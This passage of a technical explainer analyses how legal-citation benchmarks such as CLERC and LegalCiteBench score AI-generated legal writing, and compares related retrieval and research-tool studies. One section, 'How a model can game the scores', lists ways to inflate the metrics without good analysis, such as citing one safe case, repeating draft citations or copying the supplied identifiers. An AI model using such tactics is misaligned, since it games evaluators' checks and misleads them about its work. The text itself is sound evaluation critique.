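$$CP = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in C_r]}{M}$$

$$CFP = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in C_r \ \text{or} \ c_i \sqsubseteq p_j \ \text{for some} \ j < t]}{M}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $c_1, \ldots, c_M$ | The citations in the generated paragraph |
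| $M$ | The number of those citations |
| $C_r$ | The answer key, and $\lvert C_r \rvert$ is the number of cases in it |
| $\in$ | "is in" |
| $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ | 1 if the statement in brackets is true, 0 if it is false |
| $p_j$ with $j < t$ | A paragraph of the draft, which comes before the hidden paragraph $p_t$ |
| $\sqsubseteq$ | "is a substring of" |

The sum in the first two formulas counts the correct citations, meaning the generated citations that are in the key. Recall divides that number by the size of the key, and precision divides it by the number of citations the model wrote. The sum in the third formula also counts citations that appear in the draft. Dividing it by $M$ gives the share of citations found in the key or the draft, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the share found in neither.

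The recall formula works only if each case appears once in the list of generated citations. If a model cites every case in the key twice and the program lists every mention, recall comes to 200%. An evaluator therefore has to remove duplicates before counting.

### Scoring the Cleaves paragraph

In the Cleaves item, GPT-4o cited three of the four cases in the key and added *Haines*. Hou and colleagues give the paragraph a recall of 3/4, a precision of 3/5 and a false-positive rate of 2/5.

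The recall is easy to confirm. Precision and the false-positive rate both use a denominator of five, which matches neither the number of cases cited (four) nor the number of reporter citations (six, including two parallel citations to *Hughes*).

| What the evaluator counts | Citations | In the key | CR | CP | CFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct cases | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Hou and colleagues' count | 5 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
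| Every reporter citation | 6 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

The false-positive rate doubles from the first row to the last, although the paragraph is the same. (The first and last rows assume that none of the unmatched citations appears in the draft.)

Hou and colleagues do not list their five citations. *Haines* must be one of the two unmatched ones, since they mark it as hallucinated. The other could be one of the parallel citations to *Hughes*, or *Haines* again if the program counted its name and numbers separately. Thomas and colleagues, who reused CLERC's code on court opinions, say its citation extraction is based on eyecite. Eyecite would normally find all six reporter citations, so the total of five remains unexplained.

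A good way to test a counting rule is to apply it to the judge's own paragraph, which should get full marks. The judge in the Cleaves case gave eight reporter citations, three each for *Hughes* and *Estelle* and one each for *Matzker* and *Bartholet*, but the key has only one per case. If the evaluator counts every reporter citation, the judge's precision is 4/8. The bankruptcy paragraph in Hou and colleagues' *Gaps or Hallucinations?* has five reporter citations and three entries in the key, so that judge would get 60%. Counting distinct cases gives both judges 100%.

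Accepting parallel citations as correct without merging them does not work either. Five of the six citations in GPT-4o's paragraph would then match the key, giving a precision of 5/6 but an impossible recall of 5/4.

### Unlisted sources and invented cases

*Haines* is a real decision, quoted in the supplied passage from *Hughes*, but it raises the false-positive rate because the formula covers only the key and the draft. A citation that appears only in the passages supplied from the cited cases counts as a false positive, even though those passages are also part of the model's input. If the judge had mentioned *Haines* earlier in the opinion, GPT-4o's citation of it would have counted as legitimate.

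Hou and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as the fraction of citations that are hallucinated, and explain that these citations "come from unlisted sources." Only the explanation is accurate, because no step of the calculation checks whether a cited case exists.

An evaluator could exempt any citation that appears in the supplied passages, as with the draft. The false-positive rate for GPT-4o's paragraph, counted by distinct case, would fall from 1/4 to zero. The rate would then measure how often a model cites something that isn't in its input, which is closer to the usual meaning of hallucination. But a model could copy any citation from the passages, even one that supports an unrelated point, without raising the rate.

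The false-positive rate puts a rough upper limit on fabrication in CLERC. The opinions predate ChatGPT, so a fabricated citation will usually be in neither the draft nor the key and count as a false positive. If the rate is 5%, then at most about 5% of the extracted citations are fabricated, and the true figure could be much lower. The limit is rough because the extraction program can miss fabrications, and some can pass the substring test by accident.

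This limit does not hold when the draft may itself contain fabrications. If a lawyer's draft already cited *Varghese*, the case that ChatGPT invented in *Mata*, a model could repeat it and still have a false-positive rate of zero.

### Four kinds of unmatched citation

LegalCiteBench tests whether models can name the cases an opinion cites without being given any of those cases to read. Its answer keys also come from judges' citations, so Chen and colleagues had reviewers examine a sample of the authorities that models named that were not in the key and sort them into four kinds. The examples in the table come from *Mata* and CLERC.

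| Kind of unmatched citation | Example | Would a database lookup find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent or unverifiable | *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 | No |
| Malformed or incorrect citation to a real authority | *Zicherman*, cited as 516 F.3d 1237 instead of 516 U.S. 217 | Not under that citation |
| Real, but irrelevant to the question | *Rimstat*, a decision on attorney sanctions, cited for the bankruptcy stay | Yes |
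| Real and potentially relevant | *Haines*, cited for the lenient reading of *pro se* complaints | Yes |

Citing *Varghese* could lead to sanctions, the citation to *Zicherman* needs correcting, *Rimstat* should be removed, and *Haines* can stay. But in CLERC's formulas, each of the four lowers precision by the same amount and, if it is not in the draft, raises the false-positive rate by the same amount. LegalCiteBench's scoring program likewise records every unmatched citation under the label "hallucinated citations."

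Chen and colleagues treat the audit as a qualitative check and give no count for each kind, so their scores do not yield a fabrication rate. An evaluator could estimate one by looking up a random sample of the unmatched citations. If 20% of a model's citations are unmatched and 30% of the sampled ones do not exist, the fabrication rate is about 6%.

The four kinds leave out matching errors, such as an unmatched parallel citation to a case in the key.

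### Low precision with a low false-positive rate

Precision and the false-positive rate do not always add up to 100%. They do in the published scores for the Cleaves paragraph, 3/5 and 2/5, but only because neither unmatched citation appeared in the draft.

Every generated citation belongs to exactly one of three groups. Let $K$ be the number in the key, $D$ the number outside the key but in the draft, and $U$ the number in neither. Then:

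$$K + D + U = M$$

Dividing by $M$ gives $K/M + D/M + U/M = 1$. Since $K/M$ is precision and $U/M$ is the false-positive rate,

$$CFP = 1 - CP - \frac{D}{M}$$

Suppose a model writes ten citations, of which three are in the key, six are repeated from the draft and one is in neither. Precision is 30%, but the false-positive rate is 10%. A model can therefore have a low false-positive rate just by repeating citations that the judge has already used.

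Repeating a citation is sometimes right, since a judge who has explained a leading case early in an opinion may well return to it. But a model might fill a paragraph on damages with the draft's cases on jurisdiction, and the false-positive rate would be just as low. Low precision would indicate a problem, but not whether the extra citations were irrelevant or merely different from the judge's.

The equation also holds for averages over many paragraphs if each paragraph contains at least one citation. When GPT-4o had the cited cases, its average precision was about 53% and its false-positive rate was about 6%. If each of its paragraphs contained a citation, about 41% of its citations were therefore in the draft but not in the key. Some of those may be accidental substring matches.

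### Other false-positive rates

In statistics, the false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a test wrongly marks as positive, so its denominator is false positives plus true negatives. CLERC instead divides by the number of citations the model wrote.

The textbook false-positive rate would be useless for scoring generated citations. A true negative would be a case that the model rightly leaves out, and nearly all of the roughly 1.84 million decisions in CLERC are true negatives for any given paragraph. Wrongly citing *Haines* would produce a false-positive rate of about one in 1.84 million, and citing a hundred irrelevant cases would raise it to only about 0.005%.

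CLERC's measure is closer to the false discovery rate, the share of positives that are false. For citations, this is the number of citations outside the key divided by the number the model wrote, which equals 1 minus precision. CLERC's rate is lower when the model repeats draft citations that are not in the key, and otherwise the two rates are equal.

The textbook false-positive rate makes sense for a program that checks citations, because the evaluator can count the valid citations the program does not flag. Verma gave models real citations from CLERC, some deliberately altered, and asked whether each cited authority supported the claim. A positive in this test is a warning about a citation, so a false positive is a warning about a valid one.

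| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| CLERC's citation false-positive rate (CFP) | Generated citations in neither the key nor the draft | All generated citations |
| False discovery rate | Generated citations not in the key | All generated citations |
| Textbook false-positive rate, applied to writing | Generated citations not in the key | All cases not in the key, cited or not |
| Checker false-positive rate | Valid citations that the checker flags | All valid citations it checks |

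The two studies are easy to confuse because both use CLERC and test GPT-4o. Hou and colleagues' rate of about 6% is for GPT-4o writing legal analysis, while Verma's rate of 34.9% is for GPT-4o checking citations, where it wrongly flagged about one valid citation in three. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of valid citations, but it missed more of the citations with a wrong page number than GPT-4o did.

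### How a model can game the scores

A model can do well on any one of these scores without writing good analysis. The table gives scores for some extreme strategies on a paragraph with four cases in the key, and for GPT-4o's Cleaves paragraph as a comparison. It counts distinct cases and includes F1, which combines recall and precision.

| Strategy | Cases cited | In the key | CR | CP | CFP | F1 |
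|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite one safe case | 1 | 1 | 25% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Cite 40 plausible cases, none from the draft | 40 | 4 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Repeat five cases from the draft that are not in the key | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o's Cleaves paragraph | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 75% |

Citing one safe case gives perfect precision and a false-positive rate of zero, but the paragraph leaves out three of the judge's four authorities. Citing every plausible case gives perfect recall, but a reader has to sort through 40 cases to find the judge's four. Repeating cases from the draft also gives a false-positive rate of zero, even if none of them are right.

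F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot CP \cdot CR}{CP + CR} = \frac{2K}{M + \lvert C_r \rvert}$$

For the single safe case, the ordinary average of precision and recall is 62.5%, while F1 is 40%. For the list of 40 cases, the ordinary average is 55% and F1 is 18%. Chen and colleagues use F1 as the main score for the tasks that require a model to produce citations. Hou and colleagues report recall and precision separately.

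A single score such as F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake the model made. A paragraph that cites all four cases in the key and 12 others has an F1 of 40%, as does a paragraph that cites only one case from the key. The first may need a lot of checking, and the second needs more research. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which is hard to justify in law if some of the unmatched citations are fabricated. A lawyer who files an invented case risks sanctions, whereas leaving out the fourth case for a settled rule usually does no harm.

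F1 also doesn't account for the draft. If a paragraph cites two cases in the key and two outside it, F1 is 50% whether the two outside it come from the draft or appear nowhere in the input. The false-positive rate is therefore worth reporting alongside F1.

None of these scores penalizes the easiest shortcut in CLERC, citing every supplied case. A paragraph containing only those citations gets 100% for recall, precision and F1, with a false-positive rate of zero.

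### Paragraphs with no citations

When a generated paragraph contains no citations, $M$ and recall are both zero. Precision and the false-positive rate are undefined because both formulas divide by $M$.

How the evaluator treats paragraphs without citations can greatly change the average false-positive rate. Suppose a model writes ten paragraphs, of which six have no citations and four each have a false-positive rate of 25%. The average is 25% if the evaluator leaves out the six paragraphs, and 10% if they count as zero. A program that replaces an undefined fraction with zero may compute the rate for each of the six as 1 minus zero, or 100%, which raises the average to 70% even though those paragraphs contain no citations that could be false.

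Hou and colleagues do not state which rule they used. The choice probably matters little when the prompt requires the model to cite the supplied cases, but it could matter a lot in their comparison without supplied passages, where the prompt did not ask for citations. The clearest solution is to leave empty paragraphs out of the averages for precision and the false-positive rate, count them as zero for recall, and report how many there were.

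The evaluator can avoid the division by zero by computing F1 as $2K/(M + \lvert C_r \rvert)$. An empty paragraph and a paragraph with ten fabricated citations both score zero, so a model gets no credit under F1 for declining to guess.

Chen and colleagues handle this with a separate measure, the misleading answer rate. Among responses with an F1 of 40 or less out of 100, it is the share that name a specific authority instead of abstaining. In one experiment, they told models not to guess when uncertain of a citation. Llama 3.1 8B abstained in 37.3% of its responses, and its misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 62.7%. Its F1 stayed near zero, so F1 alone would not have shown the change. Mistral 7B abstained only 1.7% of the time under the same instruction.

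However, the cutoff can classify a response as misleading even when all its citations are correct. A response that names one correct case from a key of four, and no wrong ones, has an F1 of exactly 40, which falls within the cutoff. Longer keys make this more likely. One of LegalCiteBench's sample questions, about a car search in New Jersey, has at least 13 cases in its key, so a response with three correct citations and no wrong ones would have an F1 of at most 37.5. Responses like these were probably rare, since most of the models tested had an average F1 below 5 on these tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is specific to their benchmark and is not a general standard of legal correctness.

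### Averaging by paragraph or by citation

The formulas score one paragraph at a time. To score many, an evaluator can average the paragraph scores, or pool all the citations and apply the formulas once. The example below has two paragraphs, neither of which repeats a citation from its draft.

| | Citations | In the key | Size of key | CR | CP | CFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
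| Paragraph B | 8 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Average of A and B | | | | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Pooled citations | 10 | 4 | 6 | 67% | 40% | 60% |

Averaging by paragraph gives A and B equal weight, although B has four times as many citations. Pooling gives every citation equal weight, so B largely determines the result. The pooled false-positive rate is better for estimating how many bad citations a model will produce across a large set of documents. The average by paragraph is better for judging how well the model handles a typical paragraph, since one long list of citations cannot dominate it.

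Pooling also avoids division by zero unless none of the paragraphs contain citations. A paragraph without citations does not affect the pooled precision or false-positive rate, but the cases in its key still lower recall.

F1 also depends on how the paragraphs are combined. Paragraph A has an F1 of 100% and paragraph B has 33%, so the average is 67%, while the pooled F1 is 50%. Applying the F1 formula to the average precision and recall gives 68%. CLERC's published averages for recall and precision are therefore not enough to calculate the average F1 exactly.

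The CLERC paper does not say which method Hou and colleagues used. In *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, they scored their classifier separately on each paragraph and then took the mean, so they may have done the same for CLERC.

Neither method gives the share of documents that contain at least one bad citation, which is what a lawyer filing a brief needs to know. If 5% of a model's citations are bad and the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one. The errors probably cluster, which would lower that chance, so counting the affected documents directly is better.

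## What changes when the model is given the cited cases

Hou and colleagues had four models write the hidden paragraph for each of CLERC's 1,000 test items twice, once with passages from the cases the judge cited and once without. The models were GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, all available by mid-2024. With the passages, every model cited far more of the judge's cases and fewer cases from elsewhere. But the instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the passages may not explain the whole difference.

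### The two prompts

The full prompt starts with the passages, each under a heading with its case's reporter citation. The draft comes next, followed by instructions to continue in the same style, write 100 to 400 words and be concise. The instructions also include the sentence "You must explicitly use the reference cases and mention their reference ids," followed by the list of identifiers again.

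The identifiers are the entries in the answer key, so the full prompt contains the whole key twice. The headings omit case names, which probably explains why GPT-4o cited *Matzker* only by its numbers in the Cleaves item.

The short prompt contains the draft and the same instructions on style and length, but no passages, no identifiers and no request to cite anything.

### Scores with and without the cases

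All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | CR without | CR with | CP without | CP with | CFP without | CFP with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.28 | 89.87 | 7.66 | 52.84 | 71.49 | 6.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.07 | 62.64 | 0.84 | 33.41 | 7.17 | 4.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 42.67 | 0.70 | 32.65 | 25.28 | 5.27 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.00 | 37.22 | 0.00 | 36.59 | 84.62 | 4.34 |

When given the cited cases, GPT-4o left out only about one in ten of the judge's citations. Gemma left out nearly two-thirds, even though its prompt listed all of them. Precision improved less than recall for every model, mainly because the models also repeated citations from the draft. If every paragraph contained at least one citation, these repeats made up about 41% of GPT-4o's citations and about 60% of the other models'.

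The preprint also reports averages that don't match the means of the four models' scores. For example, it gives an average false-positive rate of 40.64% without the cases, but the four figures above average 47.14%. It gives an average recall of 54.88% with the cases, when the actual mean is 58.10%. The individual models' scores are safer to use than these averages.

Hou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "hallucinates the most" when it has the cases, because its false-positive rate is the highest of the four models. But that rate is only two percentage points above Gemma's, and GPT-4o's citations were much more often correct. For every 100 citations that matched the key, GPT-4o and Gemma each wrote about 12 that were in neither the key nor the draft, while Llama 3 wrote 14 and Mistral wrote 16.

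### A low false-positive rate with almost no correct citations

Without the passages, Llama 3's recall was 0.07%, so it cited almost none of the judge's cases. The small drop in its false-positive rate when it was given the passages, from 7.17% to 4.60%, may therefore understate how much difference they made.

Llama 3 may have mostly repeated citations from the draft. Repeats lower precision but do not raise the false-positive rate. If every paragraph contained a citation, about 92% of Llama 3's citations were repeats, including any short forms such as "Id." that passed the substring test by accident. Alternatively, Llama 3 may have rarely cited anything, and the scoring program may have counted paragraphs without citations as zero. If only 100 of the 1,000 paragraphs contained citations, and 72% of those citations were false positives, the average false-positive rate would be about 7%.

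Gemma's scores suggest that the program did not count empty paragraphs as zero. Without the cases, Gemma had a false-positive rate of 84.62% and a recall of zero. If empty paragraphs had counted as zero, Gemma would have had to cite cases in at least 847 paragraphs without naming any from the key. That is possible for a small model, but it seems more likely that Gemma cited very little and that the program either left out its empty paragraphs or scored them as 100%. For instance, 11 false positives among 13 citations would give 84.62%. Under either rule, Llama 3's low rate would mean that it mostly repeated the draft.

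Hou and colleagues do not report how many citations each model wrote, so the false-positive rates in the short-prompt condition are not enough to rank the models. Llama 3 looks ten times better than GPT-4o on that measure, but GPT-4o found more of the judge's cases.

### The passages or the instruction?

A model can get perfect scores by copying the identifiers, so high recall partly reflects following an instruction. A model can also lose points for good judgment. GPT-4o's recall would have risen from 75% to 100% if it had cited *Bartholet* for the rule on *pro se* complaints, although nothing in the supplied passage supported that citation.

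A better experiment would vary the passages and the instruction separately. One version of the prompt would ask for citations but supply no cases, and another would supply the passages but not ask the model to use them. A third version, with the identifiers but no passages, would show how much of the recall comes from copying. If GPT-4o still reached 90% on that version, the text of the cases would add almost nothing to the score.

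Hou and colleagues did not run these versions, but another benchmark suggests what would happen if a model were asked for citations without being given the cases.

### Asking for citations from memory

LegalCiteBench, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, tests models "closed-book", without documents or search. It contains 23,646 questions and exercises made from 1,000 US court opinions of the past decade. In the main task, an imaginary lawyer briefly describes a client's situation and asks for relevant cases. The answer key is the list of citations in the opinion the question was based on. In a second task, the lawyer has already found two to four of the cases and asks for the rest.

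None of the 21 models had an F1 above 7 out of 100 on either task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.80 on the first and 6.35 on the second. Size helped a little. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 on the first task, compared with 1.47 for the 8-billion version. SaulLM-54B, a model with extra training on legal text, scored 3.77. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

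These scores are close to GPT-4o's in CLERC when it was not given the cases, where its average recall and precision give an F1 of about 4.6. The tasks differ, but the similarity suggests that adding a request for citations to CLERC's short prompt would not have brought GPT-4o anywhere near 90% recall. To reach that level, the models need the identifiers, the passages or both.

The scores probably understate what the models know. A question of 60 to 100 words about a car search in New Jersey does not contain enough information to identify the 13 or more cases a particular judge cited, and the judge may have cited some of them on side issues. An experienced lawyer with a full database would also miss many. Chen and colleagues say that the answer keys do not contain every relevant case, and they describe the test as recovering the authorities a court relied on rather than as open-ended legal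 research.

In a separate task with a clearer right answer, the model reads an anonymous description of a real case and has to name it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 74 out of 100 on this task but below 2 on both citation tasks, so it could often recognize a case without being able to list the authorities in it. The grading model gives two points out of five for naming the wrong case, which is 40 on the published scale. Of the 21 models, 15 scored between 39 and 44, about what a model would get for naming the wrong case every time.

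Chen and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with an instruction not to guess. With the instruction, it abstained in 30.1% of its responses, up from 10.2%, and its misleading answer rate fell from 89.8% to 69.9%. None of the three models tested became more accurate. Qwen3's share of correct responses went from 0.1% to zero, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stayed at zero. The instruction reduced wrong answers, which is useful to a lawyer, but it could not supply citations that the models did not know.

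### Citations inside the supplied cases

Even when GPT-4o was given the cited cases, about one in 16 of its citations was in neither the key nor the draft. Some of these probably came from citations inside the supplied passages, as *Haines* did in the Cleaves item.

Passages from court opinions often contain citations of their own. The average opinion in CLERC contains about 11 citations in 2,279 words, or nearly two per 350-word passage. Passages that discuss a rule of law probably contain more. A prompt with four passages may therefore include four citations that count as correct and seven or more others that count as errors unless those also appear in the key or the draft.

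This kind of error can't occur with the short prompt, so the false-positive rates for the two prompts measure partly different things. A citation copied from a judge's opinion almost always refers to a real case, while one written from memory may be invented. If most of GPT-4o's remaining false positives were cases like *Haines*, its fabrication rate with the passages was close to zero, and the passages helped more than the fall from 71% to 6% suggests. However, some of the 71% were probably real cases that GPT-4o remembered. Hou and colleagues did not look up the unmatched citations, so neither figure gives a fabrication rate.

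An evaluator could probably lower the false-positive rate by telling the model to cite only the cases in the headings, or by deleting the other citations from the passages. But deleting the reference to *Haines* would hide the source of the rule from the model. A system with a search tool could instead look up *Haines* and read it.

### Finding the cases first

To write the full prompt, someone must already have found exactly the right cases. CLERC's retrieval task measures how hard it is to find them. The search system receives a 300-word excerpt from an opinion with one citation removed and must find the missing case among 1.84 million documents. The table gives the percentage of the 2,851 test excerpts for which each method found the missing case.

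| Search method | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 11.7 | 27.8 | 48.3 |
| Contriever, an untrained semantic search | 9.3 | 24.8 | 41.4 |
| LegalBERT, trained on CLERC | 23.2 | 46.9 | 68.5 |

BM25 ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, giving more weight to rare words. Semantic search converts the query and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the closest match. BM25 did best among the methods tested without further training on CLERC, and training on examples from CLERC helped a great deal.

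Long legal excerpts contain many words unrelated to the missing case. In one example, the excerpt criticizes a party's answers to questions from a company called Elk Run. BM25 ranked two other decisions above the missing case, first one that uses the name "Elk Run" 45 times and then one that uses the word "boilerplate" 67 times.

A prompt usually has room for perhaps ten cases. If a writing model received the ten best results from the trained search and cited every correct case among them, its recall from those results would be about 23%, compared with GPT-4o's 90% in the writing test.

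The search test is also easier than the real task in one respect, because the excerpt includes the judge's own words before and after the missing citation, while a model writing a new paragraph has only the draft. However, the test counts only one case as correct, even when others support the same point.

When Hou and colleagues used RankLLaMA to reorder the top 100 results of a semantic search, the share of cases in the top ten fell from 8.4% to 4.7%. RankLLaMA also chose the passages for the writing test, including the irrelevant one from *Bartholet*. Choosing a passage within a single case is a different task, but the result is a reason to check the passages before attributing a missing case to the writing model.

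### Commercial research tools in 2024

Lawyers mostly search commercial databases, whose owners have added language models to them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools: Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4 without search.

The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions on which the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The team ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and on Westlaw's tool in late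 May. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader checked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on about 85% of them.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the claim. This definition covers more than fabrication. They count an answer as incomplete if the tool declines to respond, gives an irrelevant answer or provides no citations for its main points.

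| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

(The published figures for Ask Practical Law AI add up to only 98%.)

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it often failed to give complete answers, much as a model can get a low false-positive rate by rarely citing. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI could search only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not court decisions, so its collection didn't cover many of the questions.

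One false statement makes a whole answer count as hallucinated, so longer answers are more likely to count. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A 17% hallucination rate per answer is therefore not comparable with GPT-4o's 6% false-positive rate per citation in CLERC.

The tools usually linked to real documents. In one test, the team asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It answered with a real case that a different judge had decided. The answer was false, but checking that the case existed would not have caught the error. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was accurate only in that the links led to real documents.

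These results are more than two years old. They show that search did not eliminate errors in the leading products of early 2024, but they are weak evidence about the products lawyers use today.

### Searching before or after writing

*AQuAECHR* (Weidinger, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that search before they write with systems that write an answer and then look for sources. It uses 1,116 questions about the European Court of Human Rights. The reference answers come from the court's guides, which cite particular paragraphs of its judgments.

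When Llama 3 70B received passages before writing, the passages it cited supported 68.5% of its cited statements. When it wrote from memory and a search program added citations afterwards, the figure was 4.1%. A third method, which revised the answer after finding sources, reached 25.6%. A language model judged whether the passages supported the statements, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be only measurement error.

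Scores against the answer key were low even when the systems searched before answering. The best system had an F1 of 7.8 out of 100, barely higher than the best closed-book score in LegalCiteBench. Yet the passages it cited supported about 70% of the statements they were attached to. The two results differ partly because a citation had to match the exact paragraph in the guide, and the court repeats its principles in many judgments. Some of the other mismatches must be real search failures.

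A legal expert ranked the four system types' answers to 20 of the questions. The expert's ranking of citation quality correlated only weakly with the exact-match score (0.22) and better with a score that gave credit for paragraphs with the same meaning (0.52). The sample is small, with one expert and one language model, but it suggests that exact matching becomes a poor measure once the system chooses its own sources. The problem is smaller in CLERC's full prompt because the model starts with the judge's list.

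### Correct documents compared with retrieved ones

In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating CLERC's comparison using real search. They used a language model to write 532 questions in the style of clients and lawyers, and had law students and a paralegal answer them from Canadian cases. They then tested three models, giving them either text only from the cases used in those answers or whatever the search system found.

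The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that the supplied documents support, and the percentage that the expert's answer supports.

| Model | Documents support: correct cases | Documents support: search results | Expert supports: correct cases | Expert supports: search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.4 | 76.6 | 58.1 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 79.8 | 74.5 | 62.8 | 49.1 |
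| Qwen 3.5 9B | 74.9 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

When search results replaced the correct cases, agreement with the experts fell by 14 to 16 percentage points. The score for support from the documents fell by only two to five points, partly because it compares the model's claims with whatever the search returned, so a model can score well by accurately summarizing the wrong case.

Even when the models had the correct cases, at least a fifth of their claims lacked support. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 of the unsupported claims Gemma made with those cases supplied and judged 58% of them to be hallucinations, such as applying the wrong legal test or attributing a statement to the wrong document. The rest were valid background or concluding remarks. A model given the right cases can therefore still misuse them, and CLERC's citation scores would not detect those errors.

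Even in a collection of 588 documents, the best search system found only 45.6% of the experts' cases in its top ten results, while keyword search found 19.3%. In CLERC, by contrast, keyword search beat every untrained semantic method. The difference probably comes from the wording of the queries. CLERC's queries come from judges' opinions, which share a vocabulary with the cases they cite, whereas many of the Canadian questions, such as one that begins "Ex won't leave my house," imitate people with no legal training.

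Some of the apparent failures came from gaps in the answer key. For 30 questions, experts read the documents that four of the best systems had found and added the relevant ones to the key. This substantially raised a score that rewards ranking relevant documents near the top. Recall fell for most systems because the key now listed more documents to find. For example, a system that finds one of two listed cases has a recall of 50%. If the experts add three relevant cases and the system had found only one of them, its recall drops to two out of five, or 40%.

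This checking took more than an hour per question on average. Zhao and colleagues had expected it to be faster than writing the original answers, but it took longer.

### Do the errors come from the search or the writing?

*Legal RAG Bench* and a study of European statutes seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) has 100 difficult questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each with an answer and a supporting passage from a collection of 4,876. It tested every combination of several search systems and language models, and found that search quality had the largest effect on the results and that failed searches caused most hallucinations.

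In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, with two search methods on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. They broke each answer into separate claims and found that most wrong claims came from relevant passages. They conclude that models are more likely to misread or overgeneralize a relevant passage than to make something up from an unrelated one.

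That conclusion depends on what counts as wrong. Das and colleagues call a claim incorrect if the reference answer does not support it, even if the law does. The figures for GPT-5 with keyword search on the data protection questions are a good example:

| GPT-5's claims | Share |
|---|---|
| In the reference answer | 49.6% |
| Not in the reference answer, but supported by a relevant passage | 47.5% |
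| Supported only by an irrelevant passage | 1.4% |
| Supported by neither the reference answer nor any passage | 1.5% |

If a passage of the regulation supports a claim, the claim is probably true, and GPT-5 has just included something the reference answer omits. This is the same problem as in *Haines*, but with claims instead of citations. Some of the 47.5% may be misreadings that the automatic checker mistook for supported claims. When Das and colleagues compared the checker with a legal expert, it identified only one of the seven data protection claims that contradicted the source. Seven claims are too few for a reliable error rate, but the result is a reason to treat the categories with caution.

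The last row of the table counts claims found in neither the key nor the supplied material, so it is the closest to CLERC's false-positive rate. The rate was 1.5% for GPT-5 with keyword search and 5.6% with semantic search, which found fewer of the passages needed to answer the questions. On the civil code, the figures were 1.2% and 4.9%. GPT-5 therefore made more unsupported claims when the search was worse, which agrees with *Legal RAG Bench*.

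## Why text-overlap scores miss fabricated citations

To score the text beyond the citations, Hou and colleagues compared each generated paragraph with the judge's using two standard measures, ROUGE and BARTScore, neither of which involves looking up a case. An invented citation has little effect on these scores because it changes only a few words in a paragraph that may be several hundred words long. A correct paragraph that uses different words from the judge's can score much lower.

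Researchers still use text-overlap scores to evaluate legal text. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) lists ROUGE among the measures for open-ended legal answers, and *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) uses it to score summaries of Indian judgments.

### How ROUGE and BARTScore work

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a set of measures for comparing computer-generated summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words they share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

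Each has a precision and a recall, and CLERC reports the F-score that combines them:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{2S_n}{G_n + R_n} \qquad\qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{G_1 + R_1}$$

Here $G_n$ is the number of $n$-word sequences in the generated text, $R_n$ is the number in the reference text, and $S_n$ is the number they share. $L$ is the length of the longest common series of words. A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as one match.

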